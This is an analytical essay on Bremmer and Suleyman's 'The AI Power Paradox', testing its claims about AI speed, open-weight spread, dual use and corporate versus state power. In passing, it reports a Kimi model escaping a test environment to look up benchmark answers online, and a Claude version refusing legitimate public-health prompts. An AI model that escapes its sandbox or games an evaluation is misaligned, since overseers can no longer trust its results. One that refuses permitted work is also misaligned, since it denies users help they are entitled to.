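# Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's "The AI Power Paradox": the argument and how it has held up

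## Who wrote the essay, and what it means by the paradox

*The AI Power Paradox*, by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, is an essay on why governments find artificial intelligence so hard to control. *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international relations, published it on August 16, 2023, under the subtitle "Can States Learn to Govern Artificial Intelligence—Before It's Too Late?" Their two main claims are that AI develops and spreads in ways that make it ever harder to regulate, and that it shifts power from states to the companies that build it. They conclude that existing ways of making rules will fail, and that governments need new international institutions that include those companies.

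### The authors and the moment

Bremmer is a political scientist. In 2023 he was president of two organisations he had founded, the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group and GZERO Media, which covers international affairs. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and was chief executive of Inflection AI, a newer company he had also co-founded. His book on AI, *The Coming Wave*, was about to appear. In PBS's *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), an interview on the day the essay was published, Bremmer said this was the one piece he had felt unable to write alone, because he was no technologist and Suleyman was building the technology himself.

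Suleyman also had an interest in the subject, because his company, Inflection, was one of those that new rules would bind. He and Bremmer ask governments to give such companies a place in writing the rules. They disclose Suleyman's position and warn against regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. His interest doesn't make the essay's claims false, and most can be checked against public evidence. But readers have some reason to be careful, especially with the claim that only the companies understand what they are making, because in August 2023 the main witness to it was the head of such a company.

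The essay came out when governments had suddenly begun paying attention to AI, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. In *The AI power paradox*, a short video that shares the essay's title, Bremmer (2023) recalled that no head of state he met a year earlier had asked about AI, and said that it now came up in every meeting. In May the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had launched the Hiroshima AI process. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) reprints the part of their communiqué that directed ministers to form a working group and hold discussions by the end of the year on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The suggested topics included copyright and foreign disinformation. In June the European Parliament passed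 its draft of the EU's AI Act, and in July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global AI watchdog.

The companies made their own promises on July 21, less than four weeks before the essay appeared. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to guard unreleased models against theft. They also promised to let outsiders report weaknesses, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. Suleyman, who attended a meeting with President Biden, told PBS that Biden had wanted the companies to tell one another about the flaws they found in their own models. Bremmer and Suleyman call the pledges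 welcome but no substitute for binding law. The episode fits their thesis fairly well, because a government sought safety by asking companies for promises. It also fits a less dramatic reading, that a president could still call the companies to a meeting and expect them to attend.

### "The Technopolar Moment"

The half of the essay about power rests on an idea Bremmer had published two years earlier. In "The Technopolar Moment" (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2021), he added "technopolar" to the terms unipolar, bipolar and multipolar. *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (Bremmer, 2021) argues more briefly that big technology companies have become geopolitical actors in their own right, so nobody can understand the future of world politics by looking only at the United States, Europe and China.

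The central concept is sovereignty over digital space. Sovereignty ordinarily means supreme authority within a territory, and Bremmer said international relations have rested on it since the Peace of Westphalia of 1648. He argued that technology companies have something comparable online. They build the space, write its rules, own the data people leave there, and run the algorithms that determine what people see. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer contrasted them with the East India Company, Exxon and IG Farben, the German chemical conglomerate. Those companies also had great political influence, but they worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge.

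His leading example was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google forced the social network Parler offline. The companies made these decisions themselves, under rules nobody had voted for. He also pointed to the hacking campaign against American government agencies and companies that came to light in 2020, which Microsoft discovered before the National Security Agency did. The second case shows a different source of power. Democracy Digest's *A 'Technopolar Moment'?* quotes him as saying that the companies increasingly supply the digital and real-world products a modern society needs to run, and a state that depends on a supplier for its security has less freedom to confront it.

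Bremmer put limits on the comparison between technology companies and states. In the passage highlighted in Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021), he asked readers to think of the largest companies "as similar to states" and attributed to them "a form of sovereignty". He granted that corporations exist only through the laws of states, and that their servers, data centres, money and staff are all on some state's territory. Governments therefore have ways to put pressure on these companies, but he thought that whether they would use them would vary by country.

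He sketched three futures, and tied each to a type of company:

- **A global digital order.** "Globalist" companies sell everywhere and want governments to leave them alone; Apple was his example. If they prevail, companies displace states as the main powers in a digital world that stays in one piece.
- **A technology cold war.** "National champions" such as Microsoft or Huawei align themselves with their home governments. If that model wins, states reassert control, the digital world splits between the United States and China, and other countries have to choose a side.
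- **The end of state dominance.** "Techno-utopians" expect technology to make governments irrelevant. Bremmer named Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and some of Elon Musk's work in space. If they succeed, private actors take over things that states used to provide, money among them.

The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* interpreted Bremmer as expecting the mildest of these three scenarios, in which the companies are players in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. In *Who runs the world?*, a text based on a later TED talk, Bremmer called all three plausible and added AI to the factors that would decide among them. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025), he concluded that events had matched none of them exactly.

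"Technopolar" has a weaker and a stronger meaning in these writings, and the stronger one needs more evidence. In the AI essay, a technopolar order is one in which companies hold, within their own domains, the kind of power that once belonged only to states. Companies could have such power while governments remained far stronger overall. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), a briefing from the same month, goes further and describes a world order in which the largest companies rival states "as the primary players in international affairs". In 2021 Bremmer first located the companies' power in the digital world, and in the AI essay he and Suleyman write that AI extends it well beyond that.

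### The technical terms

The other half of the essay concerns the technology and uses a few recurring terms. An AI *model* is the program that results from training, a process in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, until the model's output fits the data. Bremmer and Suleyman measure a model's size by its number of parameters. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is their main measure of how fast the field grows. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

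Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while running it takes far less. The parameters are therefore the valuable part, because anyone who has a copy can skip the training. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and change it. The essay calls these models "open-source", a term that many programmers reserve for releases that also include material such as the code and information about the training data. *Dual use* means having both civilian and military or harmful uses. Bremmer and Suleyman give the example of a system that diagnoses diseases and might also be able to design one.

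### Two claims under one name

Bremmer and Suleyman use "the AI power paradox" to mean that AI poses policy challenges and that its "hyper-evolutionary nature" makes solving them "progressively harder". They call AI hyper-evolutionary because it changes extremely fast and may come to improve itself. The difficulty grows over time, they argue, because the technology changes before a rule about it takes effect. They cite the AI Act, which was to apply in full only from 2026, when in their view the models would have changed "beyond recognition".

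This is a paradox only loosely, since nothing in it is contradictory. It says that governments are behind and falling further behind. But the claim is specific enough to test. It would be wrong if governments narrowed the gap over several years, even if the gap were still wide.

Bremmer explained the title differently when Walter Isaacson asked him about it in a PBS interview. He said he had thought of power in terms of governments all his life, but technology companies were the ones with sovereignty over AI. On this second reading, the paradox is that governments must regulate a technology whose makers rival them in power, and cannot do so without the help of those companies, which have the expertise. Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) uses "power paradox" in a third sense, for a technology too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban. That is a dilemma for regulators,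 and it involves no claim about pace or companies.

The claim about growing difficulty and the claim about company power can each be true without the other. If a government laboratory built every advanced model, the technology might still change faster than the law. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, a handful of companies would still control it, and officials would still need their engineers to explain it. A sudden jump in what models can do therefore supports only the first claim, while a company's successful refusal of a government's demand supports only the second.

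The essay joins the two claims in one step. After describing AI's technical features, Bremmer and Suleyman add that AI shifts the balance of global power and thereby "complicates the very political context in which it is governed". Governments that want AI for military or economic advantage become less willing to restrain it, and the companies that control it become harder to restrain. If both effects strengthen as AI improves, the shift in power is another reason the problem gets harder with time, and the second claim becomes part of the first. But companies might hold a great deal of power over AI that stays level or declines, in which case regulating them would be difficult without becoming more so. Bremmer and Suleyman make an exception for China, where they accept that the state may keep control.

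Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) connected the two more closely four months later in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They repeat the definition but replace "hyper-evolutionary nature" with "unique characteristics". They also include private control among the features that together defeat ordinary regulation, whereas in the August essay that list ended before they discussed who controls AI. The name still best fits the growing difficulty, since that is what both texts define.

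### The argument in order

Put in sequence, the reasoning of the essay runs as follows.

1. AI improves faster than governments can write rules for it, and abilities that once needed the largest systems soon run on small and cheap ones.
2. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so capable models spread across borders, and nobody can reliably call them back.
3. Nearly all AI is dual use, and one dangerous model could do great damage anywhere. Rules that cover only some countries are therefore of little use.
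4. States want the advantages of AI. The United States and China each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology, so neither slows down.
5. Outside China, a few private companies control the most advanced AI. Many smaller developers may overtake them, but in that case too the technology develops outside government.
6. Rules that states negotiate among themselves at their usual pace fall further and further behind, and may never catch up.
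7. Governments should therefore build new institutions soon, with the companies inside them, in order to limit AI's risks to global stability without choking off innovation. The authors call this approach "technoprudentialism".

Speed, copying and dual use (1 to 3) are the technical case for the paradox. Rivalry between states and private control (4 and 5) are the change in power that Bremmer and Suleyman say makes it worse. The forecast in 6 also depends on governments continuing to work at their usual pace. Bremmer and Suleyman support this premise with precedent, since the EU's laws on data protection and digital platforms took a decade or more to arrive. But they think that pace can change. GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI before it's too late*, a summary from Bremmer's own company, reports that they answer yes to the question in the essay's subtitle, provided that governments move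 quickly.

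## Speed, spread and dual use: why the essay says AI outruns regulation

The essay's forecast that rules will fall ever further behind AI depends on its claims about speed, copying and dual use. Most of those claims can now be tested against three more years of evidence.

### Speed

Bremmer and Suleyman say AI's pace makes Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, look "quaint". GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, had 117 million parameters in 2018. Five years later, GPT-4 reportedly had more than a trillion, at least 8,500 times as many. They also say that training compute grew tenfold every year for ten years, and put the total increase at five billion times. The two figures roughly agree, since a five-billion-fold increase over ten years is about 9.3 times a year. Moore's Law would have produced a 32-fold increase in the same decade.

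Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, measured slower growth. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. The training compute of these models grew 5.3 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, and only about four times a year after 2018. Epoch AI recommends summarizing the growth as four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, compute would grow about 3.4 million-fold over ten years of compounding, roughly 1/1,500 of the essay's total.

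The essay's rate does match one of Epoch AI's series, in which compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024. But language models started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020, after which the leading ones grew about fivefold a year. The essay's choice of starting model may also have raised its rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing that by the essay's factor of five billion gives 4 × 10¹⁵ for a 2013 model, whereas the 5.3-fold annual trend would put the largest models of that year nearer 10¹⁸. Bremmer and Suleyman don't name the models they compared, but using a small experimental system as the 2013 model would explain the difference.

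Growth since the essay also fits the slower rate. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4's a little over two years earlier, or about fourfold growth a year. Tenfold growth a year would have produced a run more than eight times larger than Grok 4's. Companies may have completed larger runs without disclosing them.

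Even at the corrected rate, lawmakers are far behind, so the mistake weakens the argument less than its size suggests. But it does affect whether the word "progressively" is accurate. If AI's abilities double at a steady interval, they grow by the same factor during the two years a law takes to write, whenever those two years begin. Each law is then out of date by the same factor, and the gap widens in this sense only if AI speeds up or governments slow down. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration in compute, though it couldn't rule one out. Bremmer and Suleyman could reasonably answer that the same factor matters more once models are strong enough to do serious damage, but that is a claim about stakes rather than speed.

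Bremmer and Suleyman's forecasts of model size look doubtful. They expected models with tens of trillions of parameters within a couple of years, and "brain scale" models with more than 100 trillion, about the number of synapses in a human brain, within five years, or by August 2028. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The leading American companies keep their models' parameter counts secret, so larger models may exist.

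Developers have found other uses for the extra compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, reports that training data per active parameter has grown about threefold a year since 2022. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving K3 a great deal of further training while keeping the same base. The new model solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 on the company's test of hacking skill, an improvement that a parameter count would not show.

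Measures of what models can do support the essay much better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon" by how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, though the later figure comes from newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a law takes two years to go from draft to force, horizons would grow roughly a hundredfold in that time at this pace.

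Bremmer and Suleyman also thought developers would soon build systems that improve themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of that ability in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test isolated research judgement from programming. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The model does not yet improve itself, since people still decide what to train and pay for the chips. But this is the best evidence that the gap between AI and regulation will widen, because AI that is good at AI research can speed up its own development.

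### Spread

Training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file of numbers, and every copy works as well as the original. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. The essay's example is Llama-1, a Meta language model that leaked onto the internet within days of its debut. (The essay dates the debut to March 2023, but the timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, puts it in February.) Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, so anyone could already download the model when it drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

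The model size needed for a given level of ability also falls. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Three years later, according to Bremmer and Suleyman, open developers had matched it with models less than a sixtieth of the size (under three billion parameters) and 60 times cheaper to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

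From this trend they predicted that open versions would follow the leading laboratories' models by two or three years. The lag has been far shorter. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, judged that the open model DeepSeek V3 had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index of ability. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The gap grows each day until the next release, so by December 3, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, it was 93 days behind.

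Other measurements give longer lags, though none comes near two years. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and its October figure for hacking skills is six to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, calculated from METR's task lengths. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models and found a maximum gap of 9.8 months. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the figure for private tests is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. All these comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released, and the lag behind those is unknown.

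The forecast was therefore wrong in a way that supports the thesis. But Bremmer and Suleyman had in mind open developers reproducing old abilities in small, cheap models. The open models closest to the frontier instead come from well-funded companies that train very large systems and then give them away. Almost anyone can copy Kimi K3, but far fewer people can run it, because its 2.8 terabytes would fill the memory of about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

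Other developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, which the essay doesn't mention, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

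Sources disagree about how much training on US models has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), cited an American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Either way, abilities can spread without anyone publishing or stealing anything. The imitator still needs chips and a decent model of its own to start from, and the owner of the original can look for suspicious customers and cut off their access, which is impossible once a model has been downloaded.

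### Chips and export controls

Computing power has spread much less than models have. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on compute at about $670 billion. Since 2022, 72% of new capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Control of hardware has so far become more concentrated, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman thought low barriers to entry might let many smaller developers overtake the leaders.

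American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, are part of the reason. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei lacks chips as good as Nvidia's, which Cottier and Bye attribute to the controls. Huawei also makes fewer chips, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Some banned chips still reach China. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,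 and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

So China has a small fraction of America's computing power but a model about three months behind the best public one. This is possible if a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a country can run and how many users it can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. Nobody knows how far ahead Chinese developers would be without the controls, or how far behind without smuggling and distillation. Bremmer and Suleyman anticipated the controls' main limitation when they wrote that governments might control the materials for building advanced models and still "do little to stop the proliferation" of finished ones, which need far fewer chips to run. American chip rules did not affect who could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. They do give governments some control over the training of the next frontier model,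 which takes place in buildings large enough to see from space.

### Dual use

Developers want general ability because it lets one product do many jobs, but this also makes it hard to separate civilian uses from military or criminal ones. The essay points out that a system that can drive a car can also drive a tank. Software security is a clearer example because the defender and the attacker both start by searching code for a mistake that would let an intruder in. The defender then fixes it, while the attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

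Moonshot tried to separate hacking ability from general coding skill before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), it removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and reward, but kept general coding. On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training had therefore added 57 percentage points, and the filtering removed fewer than ten of them. Either the filter missed a lot of material, or most of the hacking ability came with general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

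Moonshot's stated aim was narrower: to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may have achieved that, since it says the best closed models remain ahead. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count, so anyone who wants the skill missing from K3.1 Pro can download that model instead. They can also train K3.1 Pro further on the kind of material Moonshot left out. Regulators have the same trouble separating dangerous capabilities from useful ones. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware but only restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, which defenders need.

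Defensive work can even help the attacker directly. The developers of Firefox, a browser used by more than 200 million people, had published repairs to its code before the repaired version reached users. In a controlled test, Epoch AI gave these repairs to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used each repair to find the flaw it fixed, and built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

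### Does one dangerous model defeat all regulation?

Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that AI governance "can have no gaps" because AI is dual-use and easy to copy. They contrast it with climate policy, where each country's efforts add to the total, so partial success still helps. In their view, AI safety depends on the worst-governed country or company, because one "breakout" model could cause untold damage wherever it was built.

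This claim is too strong for many of the harms the essay lists. A country that bans a discriminatory hiring system protects its own applicants whatever its neighbours do, and the same goes for much domestic surveillance. The argument holds only for harms that cross borders, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

For those harms, "The AI Power Paradox" assumes that a dangerous ability reaches everyone almost as soon as it exists. In practice, it reaches everyone when somebody publishes a model that has it. For hacking, that has happened six or seven months after the leading closed models gained the ability. In that interval, rules that bind only the few companies at the frontier can require tests on the first model with a new ability and give software makers and hospitals some warning. Once open versions arrive, the rules have little further effect.

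Another assumption is that having a copy of a model is enough to do harm with it. That is nearly true for a $1,000 browser exploit. But an operation that needed thousands of copies of a three-trillion-parameter model would need a large data centre, and a few companies own most of those and can refuse customers. This protection is temporary for any given level of ability, because the hardware required gets cheaper every year.

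Defence is the area with the least evidence. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Firefox exploits depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, which a browser maker can shorten. Epoch AI data that Stewart highlighted in October 2026 showed cyber incidents flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. That counts against a general wave of AI-driven attacks, but four months of data provide little evidence about the risk of a single rare disaster, which is what worries Bremmer and Suleyman.

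Bremmer and Suleyman's own proposals would also fail a literal "no gaps" standard, because no set of rules will cover every country, company and programmer. Elsewhere they ask only that governance be "as impermeable as possible", which is easier to defend because each gap adds risk, and adds more where defenders are slow to respond. A software company can release a fix in days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop, make and distribute. A gap in the rules for models that could help design a pathogen would therefore matter much more than a gap in the rules for models that write exploits.

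## Whether companies or governments hold power over AI

Bremmer and Suleyman doubt that governments outside China have the power to close a gap in the rules. They say a handful of specialist companies control what AI models can do, who can access them, how people can use them and where they can run. Because these companies guard their computing power and algorithms, they also "alone understand (most of) what they are creating". Bremmer and Suleyman expect the companies' decisions to largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington do.

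Control over AI includes several different powers. A government may be able to forbid the sale of a frontier model that it could not build or even understand, yet have no way to make a company produce the model it wants. Much of the disagreement between Bremmer and his critics comes from confusing the power to stop a model with the power to build, understand or direct one.

### "Either way"

Bremmer and Suleyman allow that many smaller developers may overtake today's leaders. "Either way," they write, "the AI revolution will take place outside government."

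The two outcomes would threaten states differently. If a few companies keep their lead, a government is dealing with organisations that have offices, bank accounts and data centres. It can tax them, regulate them, buy from them or take them to court, but it may come to need them too much to do any of this firmly. If capable models instead spread to everyone, a state may be unable to protect its citizens from attackers it can't find. That would be a serious loss of control, but it would not be a technopolar order, because no company has state-like power when nobody can set terms for a file that anyone can download.

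In 2026, a few companies have the newest AI abilities, and open-weight models follow within months. A company therefore doesn't keep any one ability to itself for long, but it can keep its power by continuing to develop new ones first.

The phrase "outside government" also leaves out the possibility that companies and governments develop and use AI together. Bremmer gave that possibility much more weight in 2025, after others had criticized his original idea from the other side.

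### The case that states still rule

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, rejected the idea of technopolarity altogether. In *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, Drezner (2022) responded to Bremmer's 2021 essay and a *Washington Post* column that drew on it. He wrote just after Elon Musk bought Twitter, when many people saw Musk as proof that technology companies had become powers in their own right.

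Drezner began with China, whose government had asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American company. An insider at TikTok told the *Post* that Beijing would sooner let the company die. The United States was also asserting more control over companies. In 2022 it imposed rules on chip exports to China even though they hurt companies such as Apple and Intel. Bremmer himself had written that companies do well to recast themselves as national champions when the two countries decouple. To Drezner, that sounded like traditional great-power politics in a new setting.

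Drezner thought Musk's own position showed the same thing. Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, which led American officials to ask whether the deal required a national-security review. He had also publicly endorsed the EU's Digital Services Act, and he stayed silent when a European commissioner reminded him that Twitter would have to obey it. Drezner answered the Marxist claim that the state depends on capital by arguing that capital depends just as much on the state.

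Drezner's last argument was historical. Half a century earlier, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had made a similar case about multinational corporations in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*. Over the following decades, scholars pointed out that the companies' influence had not transformed world politics. Drezner granted that some corporations can exert some power for a generation or two, but he doubted that the argument would prove more accurate this time.

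Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, had made a broader case for the state in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021. In the extract in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that people in an emergency turn to their government, not to Apple's chief executive. He adds that companies owe even basic privileges, such as limited liability, to laws that governments pass and enforce, that Huawei couldn't get chips because a government had decided to block the sales, and that states control the legitimate use of force. The Week makes a similar point, that governments can break up technology companies and so far the reverse is not true.

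These are good arguments against the strong version of technopolarity, in which companies rival states, but they weaken the AI essay less. Bremmer and Suleyman already treat China as an exception, and they credit American chip controls with some success. Nearly all of Drezner's and Walt's examples show a government stopping a company from doing something, and none shows a government producing what the company produces or making it produce something else.

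Drezner also wrote before ChatGPT came out, and some of his evidence has aged badly. He cited the collapse of Meta's share price, but by the end of 2025 Meta was one of the five American companies that together held most of the world's AI compute. The precedent of the 1970s, when scholars mistook corporate influence for a new world order, is harder to dismiss. Whether AI companies are different depends largely on whether they can deny a state something it badly needs.

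Bremmer has one wartime example of this. In 2022 Ukraine asked Musk's company SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Russian-occupied Crimea, so that Ukraine could attack Russian ships with naval drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and appeals from the Pentagon did not change his mind. The example shows how much Ukraine depended on SpaceX, but because the Pentagon did not order Musk to extend the service, it does not show whether the company could have defied Washington.

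### Bremmer's revision

By May 2025 Bremmer no longer expected a clear winner. In "The Technopolar Paradox", he described a world divided between "a technopolar United States" and "a statist China". Beijing had reasserted control over its technology companies after cracking down on Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, in 2020. In the United States, private technologists increasingly shaped national policy. Most other countries were under pressure to align with one or the other.

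Bremmer argued that some technology leaders in America had stopped trying to escape the state and had begun trying to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect President Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, which dismissed civil servants and acquired confidential federal data while Musk continued to run his companies. Bremmer called this "a leveraged buyout" of the government. Companies with Washington's backing also gained power abroad, because foreign governments that regulated them risked American retaliation.

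In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer concluded that whether open societies can survive the fusion of the state and the companies matters more than whether the state can contain the companies. Alex Pentland, a professor at MIT, had made a related point in reply to Walt in 2021. According to Boston Global Forum, he called the choice between states and technology a false one because some states were using technology to increase their own power.

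With this revision, Bremmer concedes a good deal to Drezner. He now says that AI and other advanced technologies need state support to grow, which made alignment with Washington "a strategic necessity". But he can also answer Walt that a government's legal authority over companies offers little protection if their owners help decide how it uses that authority.

Observers immediately disputed how far this had happened. Wooldridge (2025), in *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'*, judged the industry's political influence weak despite its support for Trump. Bremmer himself noted that the administration's policies on trade, immigration and science funding often went against what the industry wanted, and that Musk was already planning to step back. Bremmer's best example was Musk's access to Trump, which is a less durable kind of power than control of a technology. Less than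 a year later, the same administration was trying to shut one of the leading AI companies out of government business.

### Who sets the terms of use

In March 2025, the American military began using versions of Claude that Anthropic had built for national-security customers. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out this history.

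On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to national security. That week, in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether a state is truly sovereign if a private company can limit its use of a decisive military technology. He also asked whether the people remain sovereign if their government can use such technology without limits.

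Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence. Hegseth also designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

According to the court record, Anthropic had little control over Claude once the military had it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a deployed model. It has more control over the commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards can intervene during use. In 2025 that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. So a company's power over how its model is used depends on which version it supplies and how much access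 it keeps.

The courts have disagreed about what the government may do in response. On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the two designations and blocked the wider bans. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. But she also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

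On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the courts disagreed on whether the government retaliated.

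On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The designation that the appeals court upheld therefore still stands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

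Each side says the other has too much power. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, said a supplier can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how to fight wars, but Anthropic's supposed veto was a contract term that it had no technical means to enforce, and the Pentagon could end the contract.

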